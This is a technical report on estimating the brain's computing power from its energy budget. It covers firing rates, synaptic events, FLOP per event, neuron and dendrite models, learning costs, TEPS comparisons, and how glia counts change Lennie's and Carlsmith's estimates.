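AI Impacts was "not particularly confident" in how Lennie scaled rat figures up to human neurons. One check is to apply his method to rats, whose firing rates are easier to measure. Rat cortex uses 33 to 50 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute. If half goes to the pump and maintaining resting potentials takes 4 micromoles, 12 to 21 are left for spikes. At the corrected energy per spike, this supports about 3.5 to 6 Hz, which is at or somewhat above the 1.5 to 4 Hz that experimenters have recorded in freely moving rats. The method works reasonably well for rats because the amount left for spikes is large.

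In human cortex the supply is only 12 micromoles per gram, of which 6 go to the pump. Lennie estimates that maintaining resting potentials uses about 4.6 of those 6, slightly more per gram than in rats, because he assumed that a cubic millimetre of human cortex contains the same length of axon and dendrite as in rodents, with the same leakage through each patch of membrane. His low estimate of the human firing rate therefore depends heavily on whether human membranes leak as much as rat ones.

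Some evidence suggests that human neurons leak less. In *Enhanced Dendritic Compartmentalization in Human Cortical Neurons*, Beaulieu-Laroche, Toloza and colleagues (2018) recorded directly from human and rat dendrites and found lower densities of ion channels in the human ones. In 2021 the same group extended the comparison to ten mammals, from the Etruscan shrew to humans, according to MIT News' *Study finds a striking difference between neurons of humans and other mammals*. In the nine non-human species, larger neurons had more channels per area of membrane, so a given volume of cortex contained about the same number. Human neurons had far fewer than this rule predicts. *One Disorder, Two Brains*, a review of mouse models of epilepsy, puts the shortfall in conductance, the ease with which ions flow, at about a factor of four.

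If the resting leak of human neurons were half of what Lennie assumed, the rate would more than double to about 0.35 Hz, and if it were a quarter, the rate would be about 0.45 Hz. These figures are illustrations, because the 2021 study measured only three types of channel and not the whole resting leak. Two were voltage-gated potassium channels, which are mostly closed at rest. The third was the HCN channel, which lets in both sodium and potassium and is partly open at rest. The neurons all came from layer 5 of the cortex, and the human ones came from people having surgery for epilepsy. Mark Harnett, the senior author, suggests that any energy saved could go to more elaborate synaptic connections or to more spikes. Only more spikes would raise the firing rate, and more synapses would make each spike use more energy.

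According to *One Disorder, Two Brains*, human potassium channels also activate faster than those of rodents, and human sodium channels close more slowly and less completely. Both differences should make the two currents overlap for longer during a spike. The factor of 1.24 comes from mouse neurons, so the human value may be higher, which would cancel some of the saving.

Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, divided the glucose consumption of whole brains by their number of neurons for six species, from mice to humans. The number of neurons varies by a factor of 1,213, but glucose use per neuron varies by a factor of only 1.4. A rat neuron uses 6.1 × 10⁻⁹ micromoles of glucose per minute and a human one 5.4 × 10⁻⁹, and the small differences between species do not correlate with neuron size. Since a larger membrane takes more energy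 to maintain, she inferred that larger neurons must somehow limit their firing rate or synaptic activity.

This supports Lennie's conclusion that human neurons fire less often than rat neurons, but not his exact figure. If a human neuron has the same energy supply as a rat neuron but uses about three times as much energy per spike, it has to fire less often. But the averages Herculano-Houzel calculated for the cortex alone correspond to about 4.5 billion ATP molecules per neuron per second, 50% more than in Lennie's calculation. With everything else unchanged, that would support an average firing rate of 0.5 Hz. She also counted 16 billion cortical neurons, where Lennie had 19 billion.

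Lennie's assumption that each synapse uses as much energy per transmitter release in humans as in rats is harder to check. *Approximate Invariance of Metabolic Energy per Synapse during Development in Mammalian Brains* (Karbowski, 2012) found that primate cortex uses about a fifth as much glucose per synapse as the visual cortex of rats and cats. Primate synapses could be using less energy each time they are active, in which case Lennie overestimated the energy per spike and underestimated the firing rate. They could also be active less often, in which case he was right about both.

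### What electrodes record

Direct recordings from neurons usually give higher rates than Lennie's. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* cites researchers who assume an average of 5 Hz. Part of the difference comes from how experimenters find the cells. *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking* explains that they traditionally pushed a metal electrode slowly through the cortex until they picked up vigorous spiking, which favours neurons that fire fast. The biomedical engineer David Robinson pointed out the problem in 1968, according to Nautilus' *Here’s Why Your Brain Seems Mostly Dormant* (2015). An electrode should detect about 200 cells on its way in, but researchers were lucky to record from five.

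If those five cells averaged 4 Hz and the other 195 were silent, the average across all 200 would be 0.1 Hz, below even Lennie's estimate. But the electrode may have damaged some of the missing cells, or anaesthetic may have suppressed them. To measure how active the missing cells are, experimenters need a method that can locate them without relying on their spikes.

Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador (2008), in *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex*, avoided the usual bias towards active neurons. They pressed a glass pipette against individual neurons in awake rats, so they could isolate a cell whether or not it was firing. Among 145 neurons, the median rate without sound was 2.8 Hz. Some cells fired less than once in 100 seconds, while the most active 16 per cent produced half of all the spikes. These active cells raised the mean, which determines energy use, to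 4.9 Hz. So even without the usual bias, the average rate in this part of the rat cortex is about what Attwell and Laughlin assumed. Electrode bias alone therefore cannot explain why Lennie's human figure is so much lower than the rat figure.

Human recordings come mostly from people with epilepsy, whose doctors implant electrodes for medical reasons, and the measured firing rates differ widely. *Functional Characterization of Human Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Models of the Brain* reviews several of these recordings. Peyrache and colleagues recorded from the temporal lobe during sleep and found about 0.3 Hz for pyramidal cells and 2 Hz for interneurons, the mostly inhibitory cells that made up 24 per cent of their sample. The average over both types is 0.7 Hz. A 2016 study of the same region found 1.9 to 2.6 Hz for pyramidal cells and 6.4 to 8.1 Hz for interneurons. Assuming the same mix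 of cells, the average is 3 to 4 Hz.

Firing rates in awake people are similarly high. In *MTL neurons phase-lock to human hippocampal theta*, researchers recorded 1,854 units while people navigated a virtual environment and found a median rate of 2.0 Hz. The median was also 2.0 Hz in the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the forehead, where the middle half of the units fired at 0.9 to 4.9 Hz. If rates there are log-normally distributed, as they are in the full sample, their mean is about 4.4 Hz. But some of the units combine spikes from several neurons, which inflates the rate.

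An average of 3 or 4 Hz across the whole human cortex would exceed the 1.7 Hz that its entire energy supply could support. Either the recorded cells are unusually active or a human spike uses much less energy than Lennie calculated. The first explanation is more likely, because these electrodes detect only cells that fire and the studies disagree by a factor of about five. The low end of their results, Peyrache's 0.7 Hz, fits the energy figures well. It is also within the 0.1 to 2 Hz range that *Contributions of action potentials to scalp EEG* gives for the average across the brain. Lennie's 0.16 Hz is near the bottom of this range, and most of the corrections to his calculation would raise his figure.

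### Why only a few neurons can be active at once

If the average rate is low, only a few neurons can fire fast at any moment. Lennie treated ten spikes in 200 milliseconds, a rate of 50 Hz, as a strong signal. Neurons in behaving monkeys briefly reach twice that rate. An average of 0.16 Hz allows one neuron in 312 to fire at 50 Hz if all the others are silent. An average of 1.2 Hz would allow one in 42.

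One part of the brain can be more active if other parts are less active. Glucose use in the visual cortex rises by about 50 per cent when a person goes from darkness to a rich, flickering scene. Lennie calculated that this increase could keep between one in 63 and one in 25 neurons firing at 50 Hz, depending on how active the neurons were beforehand, and thought one in 63 more likely. Even one in 63 may be too high, because not all of the extra glucose burns completely. Herculano-Houzel cites a measurement in which visual stimulation raised ATP production in the human visual cortex by only 8 to 12 per cent. By Lennie's calculation, that increase could keep fewer than one in 150 neurons firing at 50 Hz.

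The brain's total energy use hardly changes with mental effort, so Lennie argued that it must move energy to whichever regions need it. If 3 per cent of the neurons in an active region fired strongly, only about a tenth of the cortex could be active. He saw this as a reason for the brain's local control of blood flow, which functional MRI detects, and as a possible physiological basis for attention. On his account, people can do several things at once as long as the tasks do not require too many spikes in total.

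Energy may not be the only reason for sparse activity. Using a small group of active neurons for each object, instead of a single neuron, lets the brain represent far more objects than it has neurons, because each neuron can belong to many groups. Activity is also sparse in rats, although their neurons fire much more often on average. When Hromádka and colleagues played rats tones, noise and natural sounds, fewer than 5 per cent of neurons at any instant responded by firing more than 20 spikes per second above their usual rate.

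## From firing rate to operations per second

Forecasters turn a firing rate into computing power with a short formula:

FLOP/s = synapses × average firing rate × FLOP per synaptic event

The product of the first two factors is the number of synaptic events per second, and the third factor is the number of arithmetic operations needed to imitate one event.

Carlsmith assumes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, an average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 Hz, and 1 to 100 FLOP each time a spike reaches a synapse. Multiplying the low values gives 10¹³ FLOP/s, and multiplying the high values gives 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. His best guess is about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and he sees less than a 10 per cent chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

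Earlier estimates used the same formula with different inputs. In 1989, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle assumed 10 impulses per second and got 10¹⁶ synaptic operations per second. Bostrom assumed 100 Hz in 1998, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil assumed 200 calculations per second at each connection in 1999.

Carlsmith uses a range of 0.1 to 1 Hz, giving most weight to the energy estimates. He stopped at 1 Hz partly because Lennie's most generous assumptions gave only 0.94 Hz. Without the energy evidence, his upper rate might have been 10 Hz, since recordings mostly fall between 0.01 and 10 Hz and the experts he consulted tended to use 1 to 10 Hz. The brain's energy use affects the computing estimate mainly by lowering the assumed firing rate. Some authors assumed 100 Hz, which Lennie's figures rule out, and using Carlsmith's rates instead lowers the estimate by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

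### Synaptic events in the cortex

By Lennie's figures, the cortex's 19 billion neurons fire at 0.16 Hz and produce about 3 × 10⁹ spikes per second. Each spike reaches 17,500 synapses, which makes about 5 × 10¹³ synaptic events per second. At 1.2 Hz, the rate that Yu and colleagues inferred for excitatory neurons, the total would be 4 × 10¹⁴. Both cortical totals are within the range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ that Carlsmith allows for the whole brain.

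The number of synapses and the firing rate are not independent, as he mentions in a note, because extra synapses make each spike use more energy. Lennie's figures imply that one synaptic event uses about 84,000 ATP molecules on average, including those used by the receptors and by the release and recycling of transmitter. At that rate, 10¹⁵ events per second would take about 70 per cent of all the ATP the brain makes. The rest would have to power the spikes travelling down the axons, the resting potentials and housekeeping. The brain therefore probably can't quite sustain 10¹⁵ synapses at 1 Hz, unless human synapses use less energy than Lennie assumed.

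### One operation per event

The case for counting one FLOP per spike is that a spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a roughly fixed amount, the synaptic weight, which a computer can imitate with one addition. Artificial neural networks usually need two operations per connection, because they multiply the weight by an activity level before adding it. But an activity level resembles a firing rate, which a real neuron needs several spikes to convey, so the number of operations per spike is below two.

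The addition does not have to be precise. Bartol and colleagues found in 2015 that the strength of a synapse carries at least 4.7 bits of information, and the neuroscientist Christof Koch put the resolution of a neuron's voltage at 6 to 7 bits. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be enough, whereas a standard FLOP uses 32-bit numbers.

Real synapses are more complicated than this. They release transmitter only some of the time, and the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter considers it an open question whether the brain manipulates this randomness in complex ways. If it is just noise, a computer can imitate it with a random draw, which takes little computation, or leave it out, as many network models do. The current through a synapse also rises and decays after each spike, and its timing can determine whether the next neuron fires. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP per event for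 this, while two other experts thought a model could summarise or omit the time course.

Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOP covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves some room for anything else the simple model misses. Nobody has measured that figure, yet it accounts for two of the four orders of magnitude in his range, as much as the synapse count and firing rate combined.

### Counting events or time steps

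The formula counts an operation at a synapse only when a spike arrives. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, however rarely the neurons fire. This count doesn't depend on the firing rate, so the brain's energy use no longer affects the estimate.

Carlsmith replies that a synapse has nothing to compute between spikes as long as its weight stays the same. Programmers can exploit this, as Ananthanarayanan and colleagues did in a 2009 simulation of the cortex that updated neurons at every step but synapses only when a spike arrived. Conventional chips are bad at skipping idle connections. The chipmaker Cerebras estimated that 50 to 98 per cent of their multiplications in deep learning are wasted on zeros. Carlsmith regards this as an engineering problem, which is fair if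 the question is how many FLOP/s would suffice in principle. Running such a model in one-millisecond steps on a chip that processes every zero would probably take 1,000 to 10,000 times as many.

Time steps are harder to avoid when the computer works out whether a neuron fires. A model that checks each neuron every millisecond does so at least 1,000 times for every spike that reaches a given synapse. There are thousands of times more synapses than neurons, but the frequent checks roughly cancel that difference, so this calculation is not negligible.

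The computing power needed depends on the neuron model. The common type that needs the least computation adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, but it cannot reproduce bursts of spikes or a changing threshold. Izhikevich's model tracks two variables and can reproduce many firing patterns when modellers tune four parameters, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025). It takes 13 FLOP per millisecond for each neuron, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons. Carlsmith considers this a decent default. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which describes the separate ion currents, takes 120 FLOP per tenth of a millisecond for each neuron, or about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith thinks this is more than the brain's tasks require and uses it as his upper figure.

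The central estimate of 10¹⁵ therefore depends less on the energy budget than one would expect from the formula. At one FLOP each, the synaptic events in Lennie's cortex take about a twenty-fifth as much computation as running Izhikevich's model for every neuron in the brain, which takes the same amount of computation however often the neurons fire.

The computing power needed would still depend on the firing rate if either of two approaches is right. Christiano suggested that a computer could collect a neuron's inputs over many steps and then calculate its output for the whole period at once. Sarpeshkar counts 1,200 FLOP for each spike a neuron fires and none between spikes, which comes to about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the brain at 1 Hz.

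### How much dendrites add

Izhikevich's model treats a neuron as a single point. In a real neuron, inputs that arrive close together on one branch of a dendrite can amplify each other, and dendrites can produce spikes of their own. Moore and colleagues (2017) found that dendrites in rats spiked five times as often as cell bodies during sleep and ten times as often during exploration. They suggested that dendritic spikes might dominate the brain's energy use, a possibility the energy budgets do not account for.

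The best-known evidence that reproducing a neuron's behavior takes a lot of computation comes from Beniaguev and colleagues (2020). They gave random synaptic inputs to a detailed model of a layer 5 pyramidal neuron and trained artificial networks to predict its spikes to the millisecond. They succeeded with a network of seven layers, each with 128 channels. The difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which pass current only when the voltage around them has already risen. Without their effect, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

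Carlsmith calculated that the seven-layer network needs about 10 million multiplications, each with an addition, per simulated millisecond. That is 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one neuron and 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons. The total is two million times his central estimate.

Beniaguev and colleagues called the size of their network an upper bound, and a later model supports this. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) describes an artificial neuron that matches the spikes of a detailed layer 5 model at the same millisecond resolution, with a few thousand parameters instead of millions. In the seven-layer network, each parameter is used in about one multiplication per millisecond. If the same is true of the smaller model and it has 5,000 parameters, simulating one neuron takes about 10⁷ FLOP/s, and simulating the brain takes about 10¹⁸. This is 2,000 times less than the earlier figure but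 still ten times the top of Carlsmith's range.

Multiplying by 10¹¹ neurons also overstates the total, because a layer 5 pyramidal neuron is one of the largest cells in the cortex. The detailed model had 1,278 synaptic inputs, while the cerebellum's numerous granule cells have about four excitatory inputs each. Counting only the 16 billion neurons of the cortex reduces the smaller model's total to about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, close to the top of the range.

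Predicting a neuron's behaviour may also take far more computing than the task the neuron performs. Carlsmith compares the neuron to a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but cannot do what a supercomputer does. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing this directly by trying to teach a living pyramidal neuron a task their network can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Christiano was very sceptical that a single neuron could do it.

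Dario Amodei, another of Carlsmith's advisers, gave a general reason to expect dendrites to add little computation. Dendrites branch like a tree, so the points where branches combine and transform inputs cannot outnumber the inputs. A point neuron with 1,000 inputs needs 1,000 additions and perhaps 10 FLOP for a final nonlinear step (one whose output is not proportional to its input). Dividing the inputs among 10 branches, each with its own nonlinear step, raises the total from 1,010 to 1,120 FLOP. Even one nonlinear step per input would raise the total only about elevenfold.

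This argument works best if the computer updates every synapse at every step. If additions are counted only when spikes arrive, few remain, because a neuron with 1,000 inputs, each firing at 1 Hz, receives about one spike per millisecond. Carlsmith notes that if the branches still need updating every millisecond, a hundred of them could easily multiply the required computation by a hundred.

The number of independent branches therefore matters. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* describes simulations in which a human neuron from layers 2 and 3 could produce about 25 separate NMDA spikes at once, compared with 14 in a rat neuron. Updating 25 branches every millisecond, at 11 FLOP each, takes about 275,000 FLOP/s. For the whole cortex, that is 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, well within Carlsmith's range. Some branches also do more than amplify their input.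 In the same type of neuron, the upper dendrite can respond to either of two inputs but not to both together, which a simple threshold unit cannot do. A computer can simulate this with little computation by making the branch's response fall again when the input gets too strong.

The table compares these models. The figures for dendritic branches, the Expressive Leaky Memory neuron and the cortex alone are this report's own calculations from the numbers above.

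| Model of the neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | 10¹¹ neurons | Cortex only (16 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial neuron, 10 ms steps | 10² | 10¹³ | 2 × 10¹² |
| Izhikevich, 1 ms steps | 1.3 × 10⁴ | 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 25 dendritic branches, 1 ms steps | 3 × 10⁵ | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, 0.1 ms steps | 1.2 × 10⁶ | 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Expressive Leaky Memory neuron, 1 ms steps | 10⁷ | 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
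| Seven-layer network, 1 ms steps | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10²¹ | 3 × 10²⁰ |

Recent work has strengthened the case that dendrites matter without strengthening the case for 10²¹. The review *Local processors* argues that understanding the brain's computing abilities requires considering the full shape of its neurons. That may well be true, but it does not show that imitating the shape takes a lot of computation. Human neurons are also larger than the rodent neurons that many models describe. In layers 2 and 3, a human neuron's dendrites total 11.6 mm in length, compared with 5.5 mm in rodents, according to *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*. If the computation needed grew in proportion to length, it would only about double.

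*Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* compares networks of point neurons with networks of branched neurons that do the same amount of arithmetic. A layer of eight point neurons with eight inputs has 64 connections. A layer of four neurons with four inputs and four dendrites each also has 64 connections, but it sends half as many outputs. Because the brain uses energy on every spike, this could be reason enough to have active dendrites, even if they added no computing power.

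*Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (2026) connects units like the Expressive Leaky Memory neuron into networks and varies how complex each unit is. With a fixed number of parameters, a network of more complex units must have fewer of them, and the best balance between number and complexity is not obvious. A machine that only has to match the brain's performance could use a different balance from the brain's, perhaps with more and simpler units.

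### Learning

Synapses change with experience, and a machine that must learn new tasks has to do something similar. A simple Hebbian rule, which adjusts a synapse according to the activity on both sides of it, takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the usual way of training AI systems, roughly doubles the computation needed to run a network, because each learning step is a second pass through it in reverse. Benna and Fusi (2016) proposed a more elaborate model of the synapse, with several variables that change at different speeds, which helps new memories form without erasing old ones. It might multiply the computation by 2 to 30. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per event for learning, and several of the experts he consulted favoured figures between 1 and 100.

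Many of the physical changes are slow. In adult mice, only 3 to 5 per cent of dendritic spines, the small bumps on which most excitatory synapses sit, appeared or disappeared over two weeks. But slow changes can depend on fast calculations. Some synapses strengthen or weaken according to the order of spikes a few milliseconds apart, and the variables that track this timing might need updating even when no spike arrives. Even one FLOP per synapse per millisecond would require 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested that the brain may also adjust its ion channels, which far outnumber its synapses, as it learns.

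Carlsmith also argues from Lennie's energy budget, in which more than half of the cortex's energy goes to maintaining neurons' resting potentials and to spikes, leaving less than half for learning and everything else. If the FLOP needed to simulate a process were proportional to its energy use, adding learning would less than double the total. He treats this as only suggestive, because a process that uses little energy can still take many FLOP to simulate.

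The computation counted for dendrites and for learning may also overlap. *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (2026) argues that the separate compartments of a dendrite let synapses correct errors using local information. If so, part of what dendrites do is learning, and a forecaster who includes elaborate dendrites in an estimate and then adds a separate allowance for learning may be counting the same computation twice.

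### Applying a cortical rate to the whole brain

Lennie estimated the firing rate of the cortex, but Carlsmith applies a similar rate to every synapse in the brain, including the cerebellum, where firing rates can be quite different. The effect on the total is small, because the cerebellum has only about a tenth of the brain's mass and probably a modest share of its synapses. If it has a tenth of the synapses, and they receive spikes at 3 Hz, the rate that Howarth and colleagues assumed for granule cells, the average for the brain rises from 0.16 to 0.44 Hz. If the cortical rate is 1 Hz rather than 0.16 Hz, the average rises only to 1.2 Hz.

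Leaving out the cerebellum altogether would be harder to justify. A few people are born without one. Some reportedly have little or no intellectual impairment, but others have poor motor control or severe cognitive impairments. Carlsmith wants an estimate that covers everything a brain can do, including calligraphy and neurosurgery.

He adds nothing for glial cells or for other kinds of signalling, which he expects to cost little compared with neurons and synapses.

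### Counting parts can overstate capacity

The formula may also count activity that does not matter. Carlsmith illustrates this with the V100 graphics chip, which has 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks about 10⁹ times per second. Someone who did not know how the chip worked might count one FLOP per transistor per tick and estimate 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip actually delivers about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The estimate is 2 × 10⁵ times too high because many transistors have to switch together to carry out a single FLOP.

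Programmers ran into the same problem when they simulated the 6502, a microprocessor from the 1970s, at the level of individual transistors. On a computer with a clock speed of about 1 GHz, the simulated chip ran at 1 kHz, a thousandth of the original chip's speed. Carlsmith puts the overall loss, from the computer's clock speed to the simulated chip's, at a factor of about a million.

Neurons may be redundant in a similar way. Wärnberg and Kumar (2017) suggest that about ten variables can describe most of the activity in a local network of thousands of neurons. Single neurons are unreliable, so the brain may use a large group of them to represent a quantity that a digital computer could store as one number. Carlsmith thinks summarising groups of neurons could greatly lower the estimate, but he did not investigate by how much.

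The transistor example does not give that number, because nobody knows whether neurons and synapses are more like transistors or more like whole arithmetic units. A forecaster who used too coarse a description would make the opposite error. Overall, Carlsmith finds the arguments for less computing than his range more convincing than the arguments for more, though he adds that showing that some amount of computing is enough is generally easier than showing that it is necessary.

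### Traversed edges per second

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) compares brains and computers by how fast they move information, which avoids the question of how many FLOP a synaptic event is worth. The unit is traversed edges per second (TEPS), from a benchmark in which a supercomputer searches a large random network by following its links. In large computers, moving data often limits performance more than arithmetic does. AI Impacts suspects the same is true of the brain, which uses much of its energy and material to send spikes along axons.

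The brain's score in traversed edges per second (TEPS) is its number of synapses multiplied by the average firing rate. With 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses and a rate of 0.1 to 2 Hz, the score is 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. The best computer on the benchmark in November 2014, Sequoia at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reached 0.23 × 10¹⁴. In a small sample of computers, AI Impacts found about 1.7 billion TEPS for every 10¹² FLOP/s. If the brain had the same ratio, it would perform about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

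AI Impacts' TEPS score and Carlsmith's estimate use the same count of synaptic events, so an error in the firing rate changes both results by the same factor. This makes the TEPS measure less independent of Carlsmith's estimate than AI Impacts suggests in calling it a relatively independent complement to estimates of computation. The two differ only in how they convert synaptic events to FLOP. A ratio of 1.7 billion TEPS to 10¹² FLOP/s amounts to about 600 FLOP per synaptic event, compared with Carlsmith's 1 to 100. The 600 reflects how engineers balanced arithmetic against data movement in the supercomputers of the time, and there is no particular reason to expect the same balance in a brain.

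The benchmark's network also has fewer connections, with an average of 32 links per node, compared with AI Impacts' figure of 3,600 to 6,400 per neuron. AI Impacts expects this to make little difference. It also points out that the average firing rate across synapses may differ from the average across neurons, because fast-firing neurons may have more or fewer synapses than others. This is also a weakness of Carlsmith's formula.

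## How the number of glial cells enters the estimate

Carlsmith's formula counts neurons and synapses but leaves out glia, which make up nearly half of the brain's cells. Their number could change the estimate in either direction. Glia use energy that neurons could otherwise use for spikes, so more glia mean a lower firing rate and fewer operations per second. But if glia also process information, a computer has to imitate them too, which adds operations for each additional cell.

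### From ten glia per neuron to one

For about half a century, textbooks stated that the human brain has 100 billion neurons and ten times as many glia. Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues (2009), in *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells make the human brain*, knew of no experiment that supported these numbers. Partial counts made the ratio implausible. Other researchers had found 28 to 39 billion glia in the cerebral cortex and fewer than 4 billion in the cerebellum, so a ratio of ten to one would have required nearly a trillion glia in the remaining structures, which make up about 8 per cent of the brain's mass.

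Anatomists usually count cells in thin slices of tissue and scale up by volume. This works poorly for a whole human brain because it is large and its cell density varies greatly from place to place. Azevedo and colleagues removed this unevenness with a method called the isotropic fractionator. They ground up fixed brain tissue in detergent until only the cell nuclei remained intact, then shook the liquid until the nuclei were evenly spread. A dye that binds to DNA made every nucleus visible under a microscope, so they could count the nuclei in a small sample and scale up to the total volume. To tell the cell types apart, they added an antibody that binds to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most neurons, and counted every unmarked nucleus as non-neuronal. The whole process took four to six weeks per brain.

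They counted the cells in four brains, from men aged 50 to 71. The ratios below are the published ones, which differ slightly from what you get by dividing the average counts.

| Region | Neurons (billions) | Non-neuronal cells (billions) | Non-neuronal cells per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex with its white matter | 16.3 | 60.8 | 3.76 |
| Cerebellum | 69.0 | 16.0 | 0.23 |
| Rest of the brain | 0.7 | 7.7 | 11.35 |
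| Whole brain | 86.1 | 84.6 | 0.99 |

The ratio of non-neuronal cells to neurons is only about 1:1 for the whole brain because the cerebellum has 80 per cent of the neurons and few glia. In the grey matter of the cortex alone, there were 1.48 non-neuronal cells per neuron. Non-neuronal cells include those of small blood vessels, so the brain as a whole probably has somewhat fewer glia than neurons. A few types of neuron, including Purkinje cells, lack NeuN and were counted as non-neuronal, but they are too rare to matter.

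*The search for true numbers of neurons and glial cells* (2016) reviewed 150 years of cell counting and concluded that microscope studies had always supported a ratio of about one glial cell per neuron, with 40 to 130 billion glia. According to Scientific American's *Know Your Neurons*, however, the Stanford glia researcher Ben Barres was convinced that glia make up at least 80 per cent of the brain's cells, or four for every neuron. He based this on how DNA levels change as the brain develops, and agreed that no published study had rigorously determined the ratio. The neuron count is also uncertain. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) argues that the existing studies support anything from 61 to 99 billion neurons.

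In *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex*, Plaza-Alonso, Alonso-Nanclares and colleagues (2026) identified more than 13,000 cells one by one in three-dimensional images of temporal cortex from three people, without grinding up the tissue. They found 1.5 glia and 0.8 blood vessel cells per neuron. The total of 2.3 non-neuronal cells per neuron is well above the 1.48 that Azevedo and colleagues found for cortical grey matter as a whole. The difference could come from the method or from the region, since the newer count covers only one small area.

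In the mouse cortex, the same team found 0.4 glia per neuron, whereas the rodent energy budgets assumed one. A rodent glial cell at rest uses about 100 million of the 2.23 billion ATP per second used for all signalling per neuron, so correcting the ratio lowers the total by less than 3 per cent. The number of glia matters much more in Lennie's human budget.

### How much energy glia take from spikes

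Lennie assumed that each cubic millimetre of cortex contains 38,000 glia and 40,000 neurons, and that every glial cell uses 310 million ATP molecules per second, his estimate for an astrocyte at rest. Under these assumptions, resting glia use 10 per cent of the cortex's energy, nearly as much as neurons use to reverse the ion flows from spikes.

The sodium-potassium pump has about 1,505 million ATP per second available for each neuron, and maintaining the neuron's own resting potential takes 860 million. That leaves 645 million for both the glia and the spikes. One glial cell per neuron uses nearly half of this remainder, and two use almost all of it. With three, maintaining the resting potentials would take 1,790 million, a fifth more than is available, so the calculated firing rate is negative.

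Of the rates below, only 0.16 Hz is Lennie's. The others come from changing the number of glia and the energy each uses in his calculation, and keeping everything else the same, including his 19 billion neurons.

| Glia per neuron | Rate if every glial cell uses 310 million ATP/s (Hz) | Rate if only astrocytes do, at 30% of glia (Hz) | Rate if every glial cell uses 140 million ATP/s (Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|
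| 0.95 (Lennie) | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 3 | −0.13 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 10 | −1.12 | −0.13 | −0.34 |

A negative firing rate is impossible, so at least one input must be wrong. The most obvious candidate is the 3:1 ratio of glia to neurons. Carlsmith gives this ratio for the cerebral cortex, but the passage he quotes in support gives no more than two glia per neuron in the grey matter. A ratio of three or more makes sense only if it includes the white matter beneath, where Azevedo and colleagues found 70 per cent of the cortex's non-neuronal cells. Lennie's energy supply covers only the grey matter, so his calculation should include only grey-matter glia.

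The energy glia use depends on their total number, so even the grey-matter ratio of 1.5 glia per neuron is misleading here. The counts by Azevedo and colleagues imply about 8.7 billion non-neuronal cells in the grey matter of one hemisphere, or roughly 17 billion in both, which is close to the 18 billion glia Lennie assumed. Their ratio is higher than his because they found far fewer neurons. It implies about 12 billion neurons in the grey matter, compared with his 19 billion, and their total of 16 billion includes the white matter. Multiplying their ratio by his number of neurons gives 28 billion glia, well above both estimates. With 17 billion glia, the estimated firing rate stays at 0.16 Hz. Even if all 16 billion neurons were in the grey matter and each had the 1.5 glia that Plaza-Alonso and colleagues found in one area, there would be about 25 billion glia and the rate would fall only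 to 0.11 Hz.

Lennie probably also overestimated the average energy per glial cell. Astrocytes make up only about 20 to 40 per cent of glia, according to estimates that Carlsmith cites but warns may be questionable. Most of the others are oligodendrocytes, which wrap axons in myelin. The share of astrocytes in cortical grey matter could well be different, since *Conservation of glial density and cell type ratios within a brain region* (2025) reports that the proportions of the main glial types vary between brain regions. The spike rates in the middle column are also somewhat too high, because they are calculated as if the other glia used no energy, even though those cells have resting potentials too.

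Zhu and colleagues estimated that an average non-neuronal cell in the human brain uses about 3 per cent as much energy as a neuron. At 4.7 billion ATP per second for a cortical neuron, a non-neuronal cell would use roughly 140 million in total, less than half of what Lennie allowed for the resting potential alone. They also estimated that neurons account for 96 per cent of the energy used in cortical grey matter and 68 per cent in white matter.

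The figure of 3 per cent depends on assuming that each type of cell uses about the same energy in grey matter as in white matter. With that assumption, the energy use of neurons and glia can be calculated from the different mixtures of cells in the two tissues. But the axons that fill white matter belong to neurons whose nuclei lie elsewhere. A method that assigns energy to cells by the location of their nuclei therefore attributes some of the axons' energy to glia, so glia's true share may be below 3 per cent.

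Lennie could be right about astrocytes even if glial cells use an average of 140 million ATP. If 30 per cent of glia used 310 million each and the rest used very little, the average would be even lower, at about 93 million. His only mistake may have been treating every glial cell as an astrocyte. Making the two corrections together would therefore subtract much of the same energy twice.

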